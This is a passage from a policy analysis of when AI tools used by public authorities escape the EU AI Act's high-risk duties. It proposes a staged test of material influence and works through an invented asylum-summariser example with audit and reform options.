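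The provider could close part of this gap with a contract that requires the office to record how often caseworkers open the transcript and to report the errors they find. Most offices would probably see this as extra work, unless the tool's exemption depended on it.

### A proposed test in three stages

The following staged test is a proposal based on the evidence about minor tasks, not an existing procedure. The authority would move to the next stage only if the previous one did not settle whether the AI task materially influences the decision.

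| Stage | What the authority asks | Whom it asks | Results that end the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | What does the provider tell customers to use the tool for, and what does the tool produce in real cases? | The provider | The tool profiles people or recommends outcomes: it is high-risk. Any error would be obvious and easy to correct: the exemption stands. |
| Actual use | How often do staff consult the originals, for how long, and how many known errors do they catch? | The deployer | Staff catch nearly all serious errors: the exemption stands. The office uses the tool for something the provider clearly excluded: the authority investigates the office instead. |
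| Controlled comparison | Do officials decide the same cases differently because of the tool? | Both, with independent researchers | The effect is clearly below a limit set in advance: the exemption stands. It is clearly above the limit: the tool is high-risk. |

Reading documents and outputs takes days rather than months, and should settle most cases. It would be enough to accept the claim for a grammar checker, and to reject it for a "neutral" summary tool that is designed to comment on applicants' credibility. The authority should choose the sample of outputs itself, and include cases where the tool is likely to fail, such as interviews in rare languages.

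Logs are useful but easy to misread, because they can show that a caseworker opened a transcript but not whether she read it. Testing staff on closed files with known errors is a better check. If the office has kept no logs, the authority could ask it to collect them for two months, but should not treat missing logs as a sign that the tool is harmless.

A controlled comparison is worth the effort only if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone. An authority could skip it for a tool that sorts applications for an evening class, if rejected applicants can join the next course. Article 80 does not mention experiments, and an authority probably could not force an office to run one. The authority could still tell the provider that the existing evidence does not support the exemption, and leave the provider to find an office willing to take part.

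### How large an effect should count

Recital 53 sets no minimum amount of influence, so on a literal reading a tool materially influences decisions if it changes one in a million. Even a spell-checker might do that, and no trial could show that a tool never does.

Normal disagreement among officials can be a misleading benchmark for a tool's influence. Differences between caseworkers are partly random and affect all kinds of applicants, but a summary tool may make the same kind of omission in every office that uses it, and so repeatedly disadvantage the same kind of applicant. If two caseworkers without the tool would disagree on 18 of every 100 files, a tool that changes two decisions would look negligible, even if both changes went against that kind of applicant.

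It makes more sense to set the limit by how much a wrong decision harms the person and whether she can undo it. An authority might accept an AI tool changing the outcome of 2% of decisions on training grants but only 0.5% of asylum decisions. These limits are value judgements that no experiment can determine, so the authority should set them before it sees any results.

The limit should also apply to each large group of applicants separately, because the overall figure can be low even when the effect on speakers of one language is much larger.

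A limit on the share of decisions is fairer than a limit on their number, because a limit on number would let the same tool pass in Malta and fail in Germany, which has far more people. The number of people affected is more useful for deciding which tools an authority should examine first.

### Who should have to prove it

Minor tasks often have small effects, so many studies will be inconclusive. Suppose a study finds that a tool changes between 0.2% and 3% of outcomes, and the limit for material influence is 0.5%. The tool stays exempt if the authority has to prove material influence, but loses the exemption if the provider has to prove there is none.

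The European Commission does not say who must prove influence, but there are good reasons to place the burden of proof on the provider. The provider chose to claim the exemption, and it can build the tool to record the relevant evidence. If the authority bore the burden, a provider would benefit from knowing as little as possible about its product.

The drawback is that a small company with a harmless tool could not afford the large study it would need. The burden of proof could therefore shift during the inquiry. The authority would first have to find a concrete problem in the outputs or in how staff use them, such as serious omissions that caseworkers rarely catch. The provider would then have to show that the problem affects no more decisions than the limit allows. Colorado's presumption works similarly, although it starts from the form of the output rather than an observed problem.

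Before fining a provider for deliberate misclassification, the authority should have to prove that the provider meant to avoid its duties, because an honest forecast of other people's behaviour can easily turn out wrong.

### Influence that improves decisions

Suppose a search tool changes 30 of every 1,000 asylum decisions. In 25 of these, it prevents a mistake by finding evidence the caseworker would have missed, and in the other five it leads her to make one, so the office makes 20 fewer mistakes overall. If the regulator counts every changed decision against it, the tool may lose its exemption, while a tool that caseworkers ignore would keep it.

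Article 6(3) offers some support for treating improvements differently, since it mainly addresses a significant risk of harm. But Recital 53 covers any impact on the substance of a decision, good or bad. There are also practical reasons to count improvements, because nobody knows that a tool improves decisions until somebody has checked, and an update to the underlying model could reverse the effect.

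A regulator should probably count all changed outcomes when deciding whether a tool deserves scrutiny, and then weigh the good changes against the bad when deciding what to do about it. For the search tool, the regulator might ask for better monitoring but should not force the office to stop using it.

In asylum cases where the tool changed the decision, experienced judges could assess which of the two decisions is better without knowing which one involved the tool. When the judges disagree, the authority should count the case as changed without calling it better or worse.

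### One asylum summariser, stage by stage

All numbers in this example are invented. An asylum office decides 20,000 claims a year and uses a tool that summarises interviews. The provider claims that the tool performs a preparatory task. A group of lawyers complains to the national authority after finding several summaries that leave out their clients' main reason for fleeing.

**Documents and outputs.** In the manual, the provider tells caseworkers to read the full transcript, but in its sales brochure it promises that they will no longer need to. The intended purpose includes what the provider says in its marketing, so the provider cannot dismiss reliance on the summary alone as misuse. The authority then has specialists compare 200 randomly chosen summaries with their transcripts. None contains a score or a recommendation, but 20 omit a fact that matters to the claim, which suggests an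 overall omission rate of about 10%, and probably between 7% and 15%. The tool doesn't recommend outcomes, but some of its errors are not obvious, so the inquiry continues.

**Actual use.** The office's logs show that caseworkers spend more than ten minutes in the transcript in only 35% of cases. If they miss the omitted fact in the other 65%, about 1,300 people a year (20,000 × 0.10 × 0.65) have their cases decided by someone who does not know an important part of their story. Many of these decisions would be the same if the caseworker knew it. The logs cannot show how many, and a wrongful refusal could send someone back to persecution, so the authority asks for a comparison.

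Researchers run a controlled comparison using the 20 files with an omission and 20 files with a sound summary. For each file, ten caseworkers receive only the transcript and ten others receive both the transcript and the summary. All of them work under normal time pressure.

| Files | Grants with transcript only | Grants with summary |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with an omission | 104 of 200 (52%) | 76 of 200 (38%) |
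| 20 with a sound summary | 82 of 200 (41%) | 84 of 200 (42%) |

On files with an omission, the summary lowers the grant rate by 14 percentage points. These are 10% of all files, so about 1.4% of applicants, or 280 people a year, are denied protection because of the omissions. On the other files, the grant rate is 1 point higher with the summary, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the average effect across all files is a fall of only half a point (0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 1), which an ordinary trial of the grant rate would almost certainly not detect.

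The authority had set a limit of 0.5%. Allowing for chance in the panel's decisions, the omissions affect roughly 0.4% to 2.4% of cases, so the study does not quite prove that the tool exceeds the limit, and it is much further from proving that the tool stays below it. Since the authority has already found a concrete problem, the provider must prove that the tool stays below the limit, and the tool loses its exemption. If the authority had to prove that the tool exceeds the limit, the tool would stay exempt even though the best estimate is 280 lost claims a year.

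The provider could argue in court that summarising is preparatory whatever its effects. If it wins, the authority can still send the results to the Commission as evidence that the condition is too broad. The provider could also redesign the tool to check each transcript for threats, injuries and detained relatives. If this cut omissions from 10% to 2%, and each remaining omission was as likely as before to affect the case, omissions would affect about 0.28% of cases. The authority should test the new version on fresh files, because the developers could have tuned it to the old ones.

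Even if the tool counts as high-risk, the duties may not apply for some time. Under the European Union's amended rules, tools for public authorities that were in service before 2 December 2027 have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. EDRi warns that the transitional rules encourage companies to release systems before the 2027 cutoff.

The comparison would also cost €32,000 in caseworkers' time alone, for 800 decisions at an hour each and €40 an hour. That is about as much as making a high-risk system comply would cost, according to the estimate that Mills cites. A provider with a single customer might sensibly accept the high-risk duties instead, but one shared study would be good value for a tool that ten countries use.

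### Prior approval, narrower conditions, audits and lighter duties

Several reforms could reduce the need for such investigations. One is to require providers to get an authority's approval before using the exemption, which is close to what the European Parliament proposed in 2023. Prior approval would meet the main objection of civil-society groups.

But an authority that examines a tool before its release has no evidence from real use either. It would also need a lot of staff. If providers registered 2,000 tools and each review took three working days, the reviews would occupy about 27 people for a year, and much of that time would go to harmless software. The authority would learn more by approving a tool for a six-month trial and then checking its logs, but this makes sense only for tools that could do serious harm.

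Narrower conditions for exemption would be cheaper. The Commission could remove "neutral summaries" from its list of exempt examples when it adopts the final guidelines, or exempt only summaries that quote the transcript and give page references. Providers would then know whether a product was exempt before investing in it. But such a rule would treat good and bad summary tools alike.

Random audits would find problems that nobody complains about, which matters because applicants never see many of these tools' outputs. Article 80 appears to allow such audits, since authorities may carry out "appropriate checks" using the register. The audits would also show how often providers misclassify their tools, a figure that nobody could calculate for New York's hiring law. Because they draw on the register, they would miss providers that failed to register.

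Audits are a weak deterrent under the current rules. Suppose compliance costs €30,000 and authorities audit 5% of exempt tools each year. A provider that wrongly claims the exemption has a 77% chance of avoiding an audit for five years (0.95⁵). If authorities catch it, it pays the €30,000 it should have paid at the start, and it can avoid a fine by complying on time unless they prove intent. A modest penalty for careless assessments would make audits a stronger deterrent.

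Industry's best argument against all of these reforms is that they would raise costs and reduce legal certainty. In the amending regulation, the European Union acknowledges that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities have made compliance more burdensome than expected. A test based on actual use would add more uncertainty, because a careful provider could lose its exemption over how one customer uses its system. Authorities could limit this risk by giving providers time to fix the problem and publishing their decisions, so other companies learn what passes the test.

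A middle level of duties would address the cost more directly. At present, a summary tool either faces the full high-risk regime or needs little more than an assessment and a register entry. The law could instead require a few specific things of exempt tools whose output people may read in place of the original evidence:

- The provider publishes how often the tool omits or distorts important facts, with separate figures for the main languages.
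- The office records how often staff consult the original.
- The person concerned can see the output and correct it.

The last of these would help the applicant in the example most, because he would probably notice at once that his main reason for fleeing was missing. None of the three would apply to spell-checkers or duplicate detectors. Together with random audits, they would give authorities much of the evidence they need for much less than the cost of the high-risk duties.

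The 2026 amendment removed from the register the reasons providers give for claiming the exemption. Restoring them would take very little work, because providers that claim the exemption must still write them down.
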